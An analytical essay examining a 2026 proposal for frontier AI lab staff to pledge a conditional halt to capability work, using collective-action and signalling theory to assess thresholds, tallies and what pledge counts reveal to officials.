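# Conditional pledges by AI researchers and what public counts of them signal

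## What a conditional pledge is, and the 2026 proposal for AI researchers

A conditional pledge is a promise to take a stated action only if a stated condition comes true. Such pledges suit actions that would require a great sacrifice from one person acting alone and achieve little, but might achieve a lot if many people acted at once. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a large readership in AI safety, proposed a conditional pledge for staff at the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Researchers would promise to stop making models more capable for some months if enough of their peers at every leading company promised the same. A website would keep the signers' names secret and publish a running count for each company.

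A pledge's trigger is the condition that turns it into a duty to act. A numeric trigger is met when enough people have made the same pledge, and the threshold is the number required. For example, an engineer might promise to stop work for three months once 200 colleagues have promised it too. An event trigger is met when a specified event happens. The blogger Scott Alexander sketched one in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, in which staff at Anthropic could agree to strike if their company built a "looped transformer", a model design that is harder to monitor. Staff at OpenAI could then refuse to build one without fearing that Anthropic would get there first. The tally is the published number of pledges or signatures, in total or for each organisation. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability.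 Capability work is research or engineering meant to make models more powerful rather than safer.

### How it differs from letters, votes and company policies

An open letter states a view or makes a request without committing its signers to further action. In July 2026, staff at several frontier labs signed one called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked that "the U.S. government support an international effort" to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, Fortune (2026) reported, but the signers did not commit to doing anything themselves. A copy of the signature page saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 867 of them under their own names. By September, signing letters had become routine enough that some AI workers joked they had lost count, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

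An unconditional pledge commits the signer from the first day, whatever anyone else does. The Future of Life Institute (2018) organised one against lethal autonomous weapons. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee's account, says that a man at Google who signed it had promised never to support the development or use of killer robots. The demand that worried lab employees quit even if the race carries on without them is also unconditional. Alexander (2026) attacks it in *Against SURA* under the label "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". A conditional pledge is for people who think quitting alone is futile but would quit if the others did.

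A strike vote seems closer to a conditional pledge, but it leaves the decision to a union, which can call the strike, bargain with the threat of it or let the authorisation lapse. Roughly 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other firms authorised a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Under a numeric trigger, each signer becomes obliged to act when the count reaches the threshold, without anyone making a further decision. The pledge also doesn't need a union, and the frontier labs had hardly any union presence in May 2026. Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise that month, which was the first such vote at a frontier AI company, according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

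Finally, companies make "if-then" promises to add safeguards or halt development if a model turns out to be dangerous. The company writes the condition, judges whether it has been met, and can rewrite it. A condition can also loosen a promise. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Joint company promises with an event trigger have also been proposed. Under one scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor would test the models of several developers, all of whom would have agreed to pause if any model failed.

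Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a conditional promise is not necessarily easier to get from a company than a plain one, even though it asks for less. A company that promises to pause if others pause has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies rarely do. This seems right, and it is a decent argument for basing a pledge on the number of people who sign it. It is much easier to establish whether 100 verified employees have signed a statement than whether a competitor has really paused, which people can argue about for months.

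### The May 2026 proposal

The 2026 proposal starts from the observation that many AI researchers say they are worried about where the technology is going, yet keep building it. The public may conclude that the danger can't be serious, since the people who know the systems best keep working on them. The proposal suggests that this inference may be unwarranted, and hypothesizes that researchers carry on partly because each feels powerless to change anything alone. If so, a mechanism that let them act together might change their behaviour without having to change their beliefs. Part of the inspiration was the moratorium on "mirror life", in which synthetic biologists halted a line of work they had pioneered because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

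The first step is a survey that would ask employees of frontier labs whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stands in the way. The website would be built only if some version looked popular enough.

Under the draft wording, the signer agrees to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees from each of the frontier labs, internationally, sign the same statement. The author does not suggest a value for K or N. Each signature is a promise that also counts towards the condition in everyone else's promise. Once every lab has N signatures, all the promises take effect at the same time, so nobody has to stop work first.

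The word "each" does a lot of work here. The trigger depends on the smallest count and ignores the total. Writing n₁ to n₇ for the number of signers at each of seven labs, the condition is

min(n₁, n₂, …, n₇) ≥ N

so a thousand signatures at OpenAI would achieve nothing if one other lab were stuck at N − 1. The seven labs on the author's provisional list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Two of them are Chinese, and the author openly wonders whether researchers there would be willing or able to join, and whether Western researchers would still take part if the list left the Chinese labs out. Under the wording as drafted this is more than a detail. If Alibaba's staff can't sign, the pledge can't trigger, whatever happens in California.

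"Walking away" means doing anything other than capability work. A signer could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out in breach of company policy, or come in as usual and refuse to work on anything except safety projects. Someone who spends K months on safety research at full salary, with a sympathetic manager, gives up much less than someone who walks out and gets fired, but the tally on the website would count them equally. The draft also refers to "employees" rather than "researchers", so a company lawyer who does no capability work could sign and risk very little. A later draft could easily fix this.

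Pledgers would sign with their real names and prove where they work. The site would keep the names confidential and publish them only if the pledge was triggered. Until then, it would show a tally for each lab without naming the lab, in the form "Org. A: 27, Org B: 98, Org C: 125". The tallies are meant to show the public how many researchers are willing to make a personal sacrifice, without exposing any of them, which might be valuable even if the pledge was never triggered. They are also meant to warn pledgers when the trigger is close, so that they can make plans.

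Because the labs' names are hidden, readers can't convert the counts into shares of each lab's staff. That was easy for *Pacing the Frontier*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces figures, based on LinkedIn headcounts, showing that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's signed. On the same headcounts, Org C's 125 pledgers would be 2.2% of Anthropic's staff or 1.2% of OpenAI's, and nobody outside could tell which.

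Last, the author wants pledgers to be able to revoke their pledges if their circumstances change, and says they should do so in particular if they leave the lab they signed from. This may matter more than the post's label of "minor" logistics suggests. If the tally warns people when the trigger is near and they can withdraw freely, anyone who signed without meaning it can back out just before they would have to act on the pledge. The author doesn't say whether a pledger could still revoke after the trigger.

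### Four claims about what it would do

The author argues that the project would be useful at every stage, including those where it fails, and makes a separate claim for each.

The survey would go further than earlier surveys of what researchers believe by asking what it would take for people to act on their concerns. The author cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 73% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons and about AI-assisted authoritarian control. Even if the new survey found no workable pledge, it would identify the main barriers, which AI safety organisations could then try to remove.

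Before its trigger is met, the pledge could raise awareness among the public and in government more than open letters have, because saying you would make a personal sacrifice is a stronger statement than saying somebody ought to slow down.

A triggered halt would slow capability work for a while, giving safety researchers and governments a little more time. It would also strongly signal that AI researchers are very worried.

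The fourth claim is that failure could also strengthen the case for government action, whether no version of the pledge attracts a significant number of researchers or the pledge launches and never triggers. Either outcome would be evidence that researchers are reluctant to act, and so would rebut the argument for letting the industry regulate itself.

The second and fourth claims are hard to accept together. Suppose the site had been open for a year, the tallies stood at 27, 98 and 125, and the threshold was 150. Under the second claim, those 250 people are evidence of how many researchers are ready to make a sacrifice, but under the fourth, the unmet threshold is evidence of how reluctant researchers are. Both readings lead to a call for government action, and it seems any other set of numbers would too. The author never calls the pledge a test of researchers' concern, but the second claim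 holds only if it is one, and a test must have some possible result that would count against that concern.

A little probability makes this precise. Let C be the proposition that the labs' researchers are seriously worried. The probability of C before anyone sees the tally has to equal a weighted average of its probability after a high tally and its probability after a low one:

P(C) = P(high) × P(C | high) + P(low) × P(C | low)

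If a high tally raises the estimate, a low tally must lower it, but possibly by much less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that C starts at 50% and that a worried workforce would produce a high tally only 10% of the time, because people fear for their jobs or visas or think the pledge is useless. An unworried workforce would produce one 1% of the time. A high tally would then raise C to about 91%, while a low tally would lower it only to about 48%. On these assumptions, a low tally would provide almost no evidence about what researchers believe, even though a high one would be informative.

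That helps the author answer anyone who would read a poor turnout as proof that the experts aren't worried. The fourth claim still fails, because many people would read it that way. The post opens with the complaint that the public is reassured when researchers stay in their jobs, and a public counter stuck at 27 would give people a specific number to be reassured by. The organisers could partly protect themselves by announcing, before the site opened, which results they would treat as willingness and which as reluctance, but the proposal doesn't include this step.

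### Difficulties, the reply to a reader, and what has happened since

The author acknowledges several practical problems and admits to "some thoughts about each of these, but no real solutions". Organisers would have to reach enough lab employees. They would also have to confirm that survey respondents work at the labs without alerting the employers or linking answers to names. The pledge site would need to know each signer's employer to keep its tally, and the author doubts that there is a zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address. The survey would probably also need approval from an Institutional Review Board, the ethics committee that vets research on human subjects in the United States, because it would collect sensitive beliefs and intentions from people whose jobs might depend on secrecy. Organisers would therefore need a university, think tank or research organisation as a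 partner, so a lone volunteer could not carry out even this first step.

Researchers might decline to pledge for several reasons. Some think their work isn't dangerous, or that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risks. Others could lose their jobs, and with them their visas, and researchers in China might face worse. Some wouldn't believe the pledge would work. The author asks what support would make participation more realistic. A comment on another forum post, *What if AI safety employees unionised*, suggests looking at what unions already bargain for, such as strike funds, immigration clauses and protection for unvested shares.

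One reader objected that progress may depend mostly on model size, data quality and resources, in which case a walkout by researchers would slow it very little. In that case, the reader wanted a stronger pledge that committed signers to work on safety, not just to leave capability work. The reader also used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models, to estimate how long a halt could last before labs outside it caught up. The top model at the time scored 160, and the best models from Meta and xAI, which the reader considered untrustworthy, scored 155 and 154. The leaders were gaining about 13.6 points a year, so the reader estimated a gap of two to five months and concluded that a year-long halt would need people from xAI to join.

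The author answered that most people think the labs still need their researchers and that a walkout would slow things down, but conceded that the window for one may be closing. The author also agreed that the second-tier labs are close behind, and said this was why Meta and xAI were on the list. K and the list of labs therefore can't be chosen separately, because a longer halt has to cover more companies. The list will also need updating. In November 2026 a commenter on another LessWrong thread put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about six months behind the American frontier, and its maker, Moonshot AI, is not among the seven labs listed.

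Nobody appears to have taken up the proposal. Six web and news searches on 4 December 2026, for the proposal or any pledge like it, found no pledge site and no survey results. None was for the survey alone, so they could have missed a small or unpublished one. The author had said from the start that they could not lead the project at the time, and had offered the design to anyone who wanted it.

Lab staff have also been organising in other ways. After the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, employees at several companies pressed their executives for a pause, and a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff announced itself, aiming to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", as The Irish Times reported. Two months later, Astral Codex Ten described the coalition as supporting interested employees and looking into other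 models of organisation, but didn't mention a pledge. The closest thing to a second proposal is in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), which suggests that technical staff at all the major labs, including safety researchers, strike for two weeks to a month and spend the time on policy and advocacy. Abu Baker called this "an idea rather than a confident proposal". It has no threshold, secret list or tally, and doesn't refer to the May post.

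## Whether a threshold makes people willing to join

In a strike like Abu Baker's, the first people to walk out would not know whether anyone would follow. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI on the same problem: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." A numeric trigger is meant to remove the fear of acting alone. Collective action theory suggests that it does, but also that people have other reasons not to join, some of which a threshold can strengthen.

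### Wasted effort and free-riding

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the problem with a town on a flood plain. Only a dike at least six feet high will hold back the river. A man who thinks his neighbours won't help stays at home, because his work would be wasted. He also stays at home if he thinks they will finish the dike without him, because he will be dry either way. The second reason is free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's work without contributing. Even if nobody would knowingly free-ride, the town could flood if each person expected the others not to help.

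In an assurance contract, contributions fall due only if enough people commit to contribute. In Tabarrok's story, the mayor asks volunteers to meet at the town hall, and they start digging only if there are enough of them to finish. This keeps volunteers from wasting a day's work, but anyone can still stay at home and let the others dig.

The same thing happens with a pledge. Suppose a halt is worth 10 to a worried researcher and walking out costs her 4. To keep things simple, suppose also that there is only one lab and that the halt is worth nothing unless N people take part. Her payoff depends on how many of her colleagues join:

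| Her choice | Fewer than N − 1 others | Exactly N − 1 others | N or more others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk out without a pledge | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| Sign the pledge | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The pledge changes only one payoff, from −4 to 0. A researcher still gets 10 if she keeps working while the others stop.

Whether she signs therefore depends on how often her signature would be pivotal, meaning that the pledge triggers with it and doesn't trigger without it. Let q be the probability that exactly N − 1 others sign, and p the probability that N or more do. Signing is worth 6(p + q) and staying out is worth 10p, so she does better by signing if

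q / (p + q) > 4/10

For her to be willing to sign, her signature has to be the deciding one in more than 40% of the cases where the pledge would trigger with her on it. The 40% is what she would lose by walking out divided by the value of the halt.

This condition is hard to meet in a large group. Suppose 200 people might sign, the threshold is 100, and she thinks each of the other 199 is as likely to sign as not. Her signature then decides only about 10% of the cases where the pledge triggers, so she would sign only if she lost about 1 by walking out, instead of 4. If she thinks each colleague has only a 30% chance of signing, her signature decides about 58% of those cases and she would sign, but the pledge will almost never trigger. So a purely self-interested researcher would sign a pledge that looks hopeless but not one that looks likely to work.

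Few people are this calculating, and someone who would consider a walkout is probably less so than most. If guilt or lost respect would take 4 off her payoff from letting colleagues carry the burden, that payoff falls from 10 to 6 and she gains nothing by free-riding. She can feel guilty without anyone knowing she didn't sign, but she loses respect only if others find out. While the signers' names are secret, nobody can tell who has declined to sign, so the secrecy protects free-riders as well as signers.

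The mayor could completely remove the temptation to leave the work to others by announcing that it will start only if everyone in town agrees, since every volunteer would then be needed. But a single refusal would stop the work, and the town would flood. No lab with thousands of employees could meet such a condition, though a small group might. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a dozen top AI researchers threatened to quit, their company would want to negotiate. If that's right, those twelve could sign a pledge with a threshold of twelve, and none of them could leave it to the rest.

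### Refunds, and payments for failure

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about refunds. Neighbours each offer any sum towards a streetlight, and a collector buys it if the offers cover its cost and otherwise returns the money. Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. If both offer nothing, neither can do better by changing their offer alone, since neither would pay the whole cost. But neither would sensibly offer 0.6 or more, so an offer of 0.4 or less can never buy the light. A slightly larger offer might, and the money is returned if the light isn't bought. Once both see this, both offer more than 0.4, and they end up paying for the light between them.

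This argument requires each neighbour to know what the light is worth to the other, which Bagnoli and Lipman admit is a very strong assumption. Without it, they say, people may offer too little and gamble on others making up the difference. AI lab employees lack this knowledge because they can't see how worried their colleagues are. The argument also assumes that people play sensibly. In *Voluntary provision of public goods*, Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992) used laboratory experiments to test whether players choose the strategies the theory requires in a version of the game with several units of the good. Even a good result in such a game would be limited evidence about a walkout, because the players contribute money, while a pledger only makes a promise.

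Tabarrok is less confident about ordinary assurance contracts. When the threshold is everyone, both everyone signing and nobody signing are stable outcomes. He counts over 33 million equilibria in a game with 25 people, and the good is provided in only one of them. Pessimism is also self-fulfilling. If signing has even a slight downside and I expect you not to sign, I won't sign either, which leaves you with no reason to sign.

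Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract pays everyone who signed if the contract fails, which gives people who expect it to fail a reason to sign. If everyone must sign for the contract to succeed, signing is the better choice whatever the others do, so the contract succeeds and the organiser never has to pay.

The remedy is less reliable when people don't know each other's preferences. Tabarrok finds that the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time if the values people place on the good are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, but over 99% of the time if they cluster tightly around the middle. Opinions about a halt are probably closer to evenly spread, since some lab staff would welcome one and others think it would do harm.

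The payments would also be large. In the example with 200 researchers, the payment for failure would have to be about 3.7 to persuade our researcher to sign, which is nearly as much as she would lose from the walkout. Tabarrok's organiser is an entrepreneur who takes this risk because he profits when the contract succeeds, but the organiser of a pledge earns nothing from a halt and would need a rich donor. Payments would also attract staff who don't care about the danger and expect the pledge to fail, which is a serious flaw if the tally is supposed to show how many people are worried.

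### Personal thresholds and the live tally

In real labs, some people would act only after many colleagues had, while others would need far fewer. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) models these differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* by giving each person their own threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. This threshold is a fact about the person, unlike N, which the organisers choose. For example, he expects teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before they join than teachers with tenure do.

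Mark Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends after the first person breaks the window because nobody is willing to be the second rioter.

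Granovetter finds the same sensitivity when the 100 people's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. So an organiser who knew only the average level of concern at a lab could predict very little about how many people would walk out.

A conditional pledge can work even without the missing person. Everyone in the second crowd would riot if the other 99 did, but they never find this out because they act one after another. Suppose an organiser had privately asked each of them to promise to act if 50 people promised. Exactly 50 have thresholds low enough to agree, so the pledge takes effect, and the other 50 then join one by one. This is probably the best theoretical argument for conditional pledges, but it assumes that people act once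 enough others have, rather than free-riding.

The organisers wouldn't have to choose N. A pledge site could ask each researcher how many colleagues would have to join, and then look for the largest group whose conditions all hold. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose a similar method for countries in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. Each country passes a law stating how much it will cut its emissions, depending on how much the world cuts, and a calculation finds the largest set of cuts that satisfies all the laws. In their example, country A offers to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D later offer 8 each if the world total reaches 30. The four offers add up to 34, so they all become binding at once, without a treaty.

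In theory, countries that can talk beforehand should reach an outcome that no group of them could improve on by itself. The evidence so far comes from computer simulations. In a simple emissions game, learning programs did significantly better with the mechanism than without negotiations, but fell short of the theoretical best. Heitzig and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm caused the shortfall. Results in a richer climate model were mixed.

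The May proposal's live tally partly recreates the problem in the square. According to *Threshold models of social influence* (2009), people decide whether to join a cause partly by judging its chance of success from how many others have joined. A tally that climbs quickly will therefore draw in more cautious people. If it stays at 27, someone who would have signed at 60 may not think signing is worthwhile, even though the pledge makes it safe.

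The tally also changes the incentive to free-ride. If the threshold is 100, the count is 99 and every other lab has reached its number, the next signer knows that she is pivotal and gains 6 by signing. But everyone else at her lab can see the same count and may wait for somebody else to sign, though a deadline would limit the waiting. Once the count reaches 100, another signature adds nothing, so the list could stop there, with no margin for withdrawals.

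Hiding the labs' names complicates this further. If the threshold is 100 and the tallies are 27, 98 and 125, a researcher can't tell whether her lab is two signatures short or has 25 to spare unless she signs and sees which number goes up.

### The odds when every lab has to reach N

Suppose each of the seven labs on the provisional list has a 70% chance of reaching N, independently of the others. The chance that all seven do is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. For the pledge to have a 50% chance of taking effect, each lab would need a chance of about 91%.

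Labs could also differ by luck alone. Granovetter imagines drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly, as in his first example. More than half of these crowds would end up with one rioter or none. If seven labs were like seven such crowds, the chance that all of them would have more than one person join would be less than 1%.

In practice, the labs' chances of reaching N are correlated, because their staff read the same news and often know each other. If all seven always succeeded or failed together, the chance of triggering the pledge would be the full 70%. In an intermediate case, a frightening incident might raise each lab's chance to 95% half the time, with the chance at 45% otherwise. The average is still 70%, but the chance that all seven reach N rises to about 35%. A pledge of this kind is therefore most likely to trigger just after an incident that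 alarms staff at all the labs.

Even if the labs' decisions are correlated, the odds that the pledge triggers can't exceed the odds at the least willing lab. If Alibaba and DeepSeek each had a 5% chance and the labs were independent, the pledge would trigger about once in 2,400 attempts, and dropping those two would raise the odds to 17%. Campaigners who ask companies for promises face the same difficulty. SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) reports a demand that every chief executive commit to pausing "if every other lab does the same", and says that getting all the Chinese companies to agree "seems impossible".

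Other conditions would be easier to meet. In the table below, each lab is assumed to have a 70% chance of reaching N. For the pooled total, the number of signers at each lab is also assumed to follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| Condition | Labs independent | Labs perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| N at each of seven labs | 8% | 70% |
| N at each of five labs | 17% | 70% |
| N at each of three labs | 34% | 70% |
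| N at any five of the seven | 65% | 70% |
| A pooled total of 7N | 92% | 70% |

The pooled total works best when the labs are independent, because a surplus at one makes up for a shortfall at another. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* describes such a pledge, in which people promise to march in Washington if 100,000 sign up. Where the signers work doesn't matter for a march, but it matters for a race between labs, because staff at two or three labs could supply all 7N signatures while the others carried on. A halt like that might be worth much less than 10 to someone who worries about the competition. Pooling also makes each signature matter less. With 1,400 potential signers and a threshold of 700, our researcher's signature would be the deciding one in about 4% of the triggering cases, down from 10%.

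A shorter list of labs also lets some rivals continue, but this may be acceptable for a halt of a few months, and the every-lab condition looks too strict. Poor odds also discourage people from signing. If the pledge has an 8% chance of triggering, signing is worth at most about 0.5 to our researcher, even if her signature always decides whether it triggers. A one-in-eight chance that her name leaks and she loses her job, a loss of 4, would cancel that out.

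### After the trigger

All of this depends on signers keeping their promise. Tabarrok assumes that the contract can be enforced, and Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, though they noted that weakly binding laws might need monitoring and sanctions. The streetlight collector has the money in hand before he buys anything, but a researcher pledges to withhold several months of work, which no website can collect in advance.

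The trigger also removes the reason for joining. One missing signature can prevent the halt before the trigger, but one person going back to work afterwards barely affects it. Suppose 700 people have walked out, 100 from each lab, and the value of the halt falls in proportion as they return. Our researcher loses about 0.014 by going back and saves most of the 4. Bagnoli and Lipman find the same problem when people contribute to streetlights. If the group can buy one light or several, someone who cuts her contribution loses only part of the benefit, so people have a reason to free-ride again.

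If enough people think this way, those who stay out lose 4 and gain nothing, which is what the pledge was supposed to prevent. Even someone who would never break her own word has to consider this risk before signing. At these payoffs, walking out is worthwhile only if she thinks the halt has at least a 40% chance of holding.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer that neither did. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to solve this problem. But conditional commitments are typically much harder for one person to construct, probably because she has to bind herself to more complicated behaviour.

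The May proposal does have one way of holding people to their word, since the site publishes their names when the pledge triggers. If someone went back in the second week, her colleagues and the press would know, and she would stay out if the embarrassment outweighed what she gained by returning. Organisers could also make the duty last only while at least N people from each lab were still out. No one would then have to stay out alone for long, and when exactly N were out at her lab, each person there would be pivotal again.

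The drawback is that one person could end the halt for everyone by going back to work. Extra signers would provide a margin, but some people could then leave without ending the halt. If 120 people had stopped work at a lab with a threshold of 100, the first 20 could go back, and the others would see them go. Granovetter warns that departures can spread through a crowd the same way joining does, which he calls "a reverse bandwagon".

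## What a count of pledges can reveal

Even a pledge that never triggers could be useful if the number of signers persuaded governments and the public that researchers are worried. The May proposal's author expects a pledge to be more persuasive than an open letter because signers are offering to give something up. How much they are offering depends on how likely the pledge is to trigger.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

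Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that conveys a belief because someone without that belief would not accept the loss it involves. If an engineer tells a pollster that she is worried about AI, her statement is cheap talk. If she resigns and gives up her unvested shares, she sends a costly signal, because an unworried engineer would have kept the shares.

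A conditional pledge falls between the two. Its expected cost is the cost of acting times the chance that the pledge triggers, plus the risk of exposure. Suppose a walkout would cost a researcher $300,000 in pay, shares and job prospects. The table applies several odds to this figure, including two from the previous section for a seven-lab pledge.

| Chance that the pledge triggers | Expected cost of the walkout |
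|---|---|
| 1 in 2,400 (two labs very unlikely to reach N) | $125 |
| 2% | $6,000 |
| 8% (every lab 70% likely to reach N) | $24,000 |
| 50% | $150,000 |

If there is also a 1% chance that her name leaks and she loses the same $300,000, that adds $3,000 to her expected loss. When the pledge's condition is unlikely to be met, most of her expected loss therefore comes from a possible leak, so a more secure website would make her signature a weaker signal.

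An open letter has no trigger, but anyone who signs it under her own name is exposed immediately. If being known as a critic costs her $15,000 in her career, the letter costs more than a pledge with a 2% chance of triggering, which has an expected cost of $9,000 including the leak. On these invented figures, the pledge is the stronger statement only if its chance of triggering is above 4%. The proposal's claim is therefore probably false of a pledge that needs signatures from Alibaba, though it could be true of one that might well trigger.

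The cost also has to deter people who aren't worried. At odds of 1 in 2,400, an unworried engineer might sign to please a friend, because her expected loss is only $125. She would be much less likely to do that at 50%, where the expected loss is $150,000.

Signing and staying on the list both become stronger signals as the tally nears the threshold. Someone who signed casually when the count was 27 can still revoke at 95. If the other labs have all reached their thresholds, those who stay are accepting a large risk. The early count is weak evidence partly because it includes everyone who plans to leave later.

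Even near the threshold, a signer risks $300,000 only if she intends to keep her promise. If she would rather break it and accept $20,000 worth of embarrassment when the site publishes her name, she risks at most $20,000. Readers can't tell from the tally how many signers would do this.

### When officials can learn from the number

Officials would have to infer from a tally both how many researchers are worried and whether they are right to be. Some economic models of protest address the second question. In these models, each person has some private evidence about which policy is best, and a policymaker tries to infer what they collectively know from how many take part.

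Turnout is hard to interpret because people also take part for other reasons. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a model in which some extremists protest whatever their private evidence, to push the leader towards the policy they want. Some moderates stay at home because they care little which policy wins. Only "activist moderates" act on what they know, so the leader discounts the turnout for extremists and changes policy if the estimated number of activist moderates exceeds a critical threshold.

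Suppose 125 people at a lab pledge, and an official thinks 80 of them were already convinced of the danger when they took the job. She would learn something only from the other 45. A pledge from a researcher who became worried after working on the models is better evidence than one from a researcher who arrived worried, but both add one to the count.

*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) found that if each person's evidence is too imprecise, a policymaker learns nothing from a petition that is free to sign, however many informed people there are. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) explains why with a simpler version of the model.

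A signature changes the outcome only when one more name would convince the official. If the official is reluctant to act, convincing her takes many names, so in that situation many people must have seen worrying evidence. That is more than enough to convince a potential signer who was keener on action to begin with, so he signs even if his own evidence is reassuring. If everyone reasons like this, the count doesn't depend on anybody's evidence, and the official is right to ignore it.

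The condition is fairly simple. Let r be the probability that one person's evidence points the right way. Let V be the official's gain from acting when action is needed, divided by her loss from acting when it isn't, and let v be the same ratio for the signers. If action is equally likely to be needed or not, the official can't learn anything from the petition when

V < v × ((1 − r) / r)²

For example, suppose an official thinks a needless halt would be three times as bad as missing a necessary one (V = 1/3), and researchers think the reverse (v = 3). The petition is then uninformative if r is below 75%. Adding signers doesn't help, because the number of signers isn't in the formula. If the official could commit in advance to act at a certain count, that would help, because the petition would then work like an election.

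Battaglini and colleagues tested the theory on 177 people in a laboratory and 721 online, and found them less strategic than it predicts. A computer picked one of two jars, one with 60 gold balls and 40 silver, the other with 40 gold and 60 silver. Each "citizen" privately drew a ball from the picked jar and could send policymakers the message "Do not choose the Silver Jar". The policymakers saw only the number of messages before choosing a jar.

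In one version, the two sides' payoffs conflicted so much that, in theory, the messages should not have depended on the balls. In fact, at least 82% of citizens sent the message after drawing gold, compared with 35–40% after drawing silver. When the two sides' interests were closer, only 12–15% sent it after drawing silver. Conflict therefore made the count less informative, though still of some use, and policymakers paid less attention to it. This is encouraging for petitions, although it is harder to be honest about an employer than about the colour of a ball.

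The messages also became more informative when citizens saw what everyone in their group of five had drawn. Researchers who compare notes before they sign might make a pledge more informative in the same way. But in theory each group acts as one person, so 50 signatures from ten such groups amount to ten reports. Online petitions have a related weakness. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (2013) argues that signers are influenced by knowing that others have already signed. If so, later signatures partly repeat earlier ones.

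A count can be more credible when taking part is a burden. *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) adds this burden to Battaglini's model and finds that people fall into three groups. Those who would find it a heavy burden never take part, and those who enjoy taking part always do. The rest take part only if their evidence is worrying, so the policymaker learns only from them. At a lab, an engineer whose visa depends on her job might never sign, while a safety researcher with a sympathetic manager might sign whatever the evidence. The informative signers are those who could bear a walkout but would much rather avoid one.

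This is a good argument for pledges over petitions, but people in the model give something up by taking part, whereas a pledger does so only if the pledge triggers. A pledge that is unlikely to trigger is therefore close to Battaglini's petition, which people sign without giving anything up, and it has the same weakness.

Battaglini and colleagues doubt that requiring a personal sacrifice makes signatures much more informative in a large crowd. One signature almost never decides the outcome, so anyone who would lose something real by signing shouldn't sign, whatever she knows. Ekmekci and Lauermann answer that people may care about everyone affected. As the population grows, the chance of tipping the decision shrinks but the number of people who benefit rises, and the two effects cancel out. Caring about everyone affected seems a reasonable description of researchers who fear a catastrophe.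 But if the stakes look so high that they would sign on almost any evidence, their signatures stop being informative.

Ekmekci and Lauermann also find that a count can suddenly become worthless as it gets noisier. Officials respond less to a count that is hard to interpret, so people have less reason to take part, and the count becomes even harder to interpret. Past a certain point, the only stable outcome is that officials ignore it. Organisers who add random noise to a tally to protect signers would need to allow for this risk.

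### Reading 56 signatures

Working out how many researchers are worried should be easier than working out whether they are right, but it still requires knowing how readily they sign. Imagine a lab with 2,000 staff, where 1% of the unworried would sign the pledge. The expected count depends on how many people are worried and on how many of those are willing to sign:

| Share of staff who are worried | 10% of the worried sign | 4% of the worried sign |
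|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56 | 32 |
| 60% | 128 | 56 |

If 10% of worried staff sign, 56 signatures suggest about 560 worried people, and 128 suggest about 1,280. Chance would typically move these counts by only 7 to 11 signatures, so nobody would confuse the two. But if fear of the employer cuts the signing rate to 4%, a lab where most people are worried would also produce about 56 signatures.

An observer can work backwards from the count with

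share worried = (share who signed − u) / (s − u)

where s is the signing rate among worried staff and u is the rate among the rest. Fifty-six signatures are 2.8% of 2,000. With u at 1%, that means 10% of staff are worried if s is 19%, and all of them are if s is 2.8%. The count can't be read without the signing rate.

Suppose an official thinks the two rows of the table are equally likely, and so are the two columns. A count near 128 would convince her that most of the lab is worried, and a count near 32 would convince her that most of it isn't. A count of 56 would leave her as unsure as she was before.

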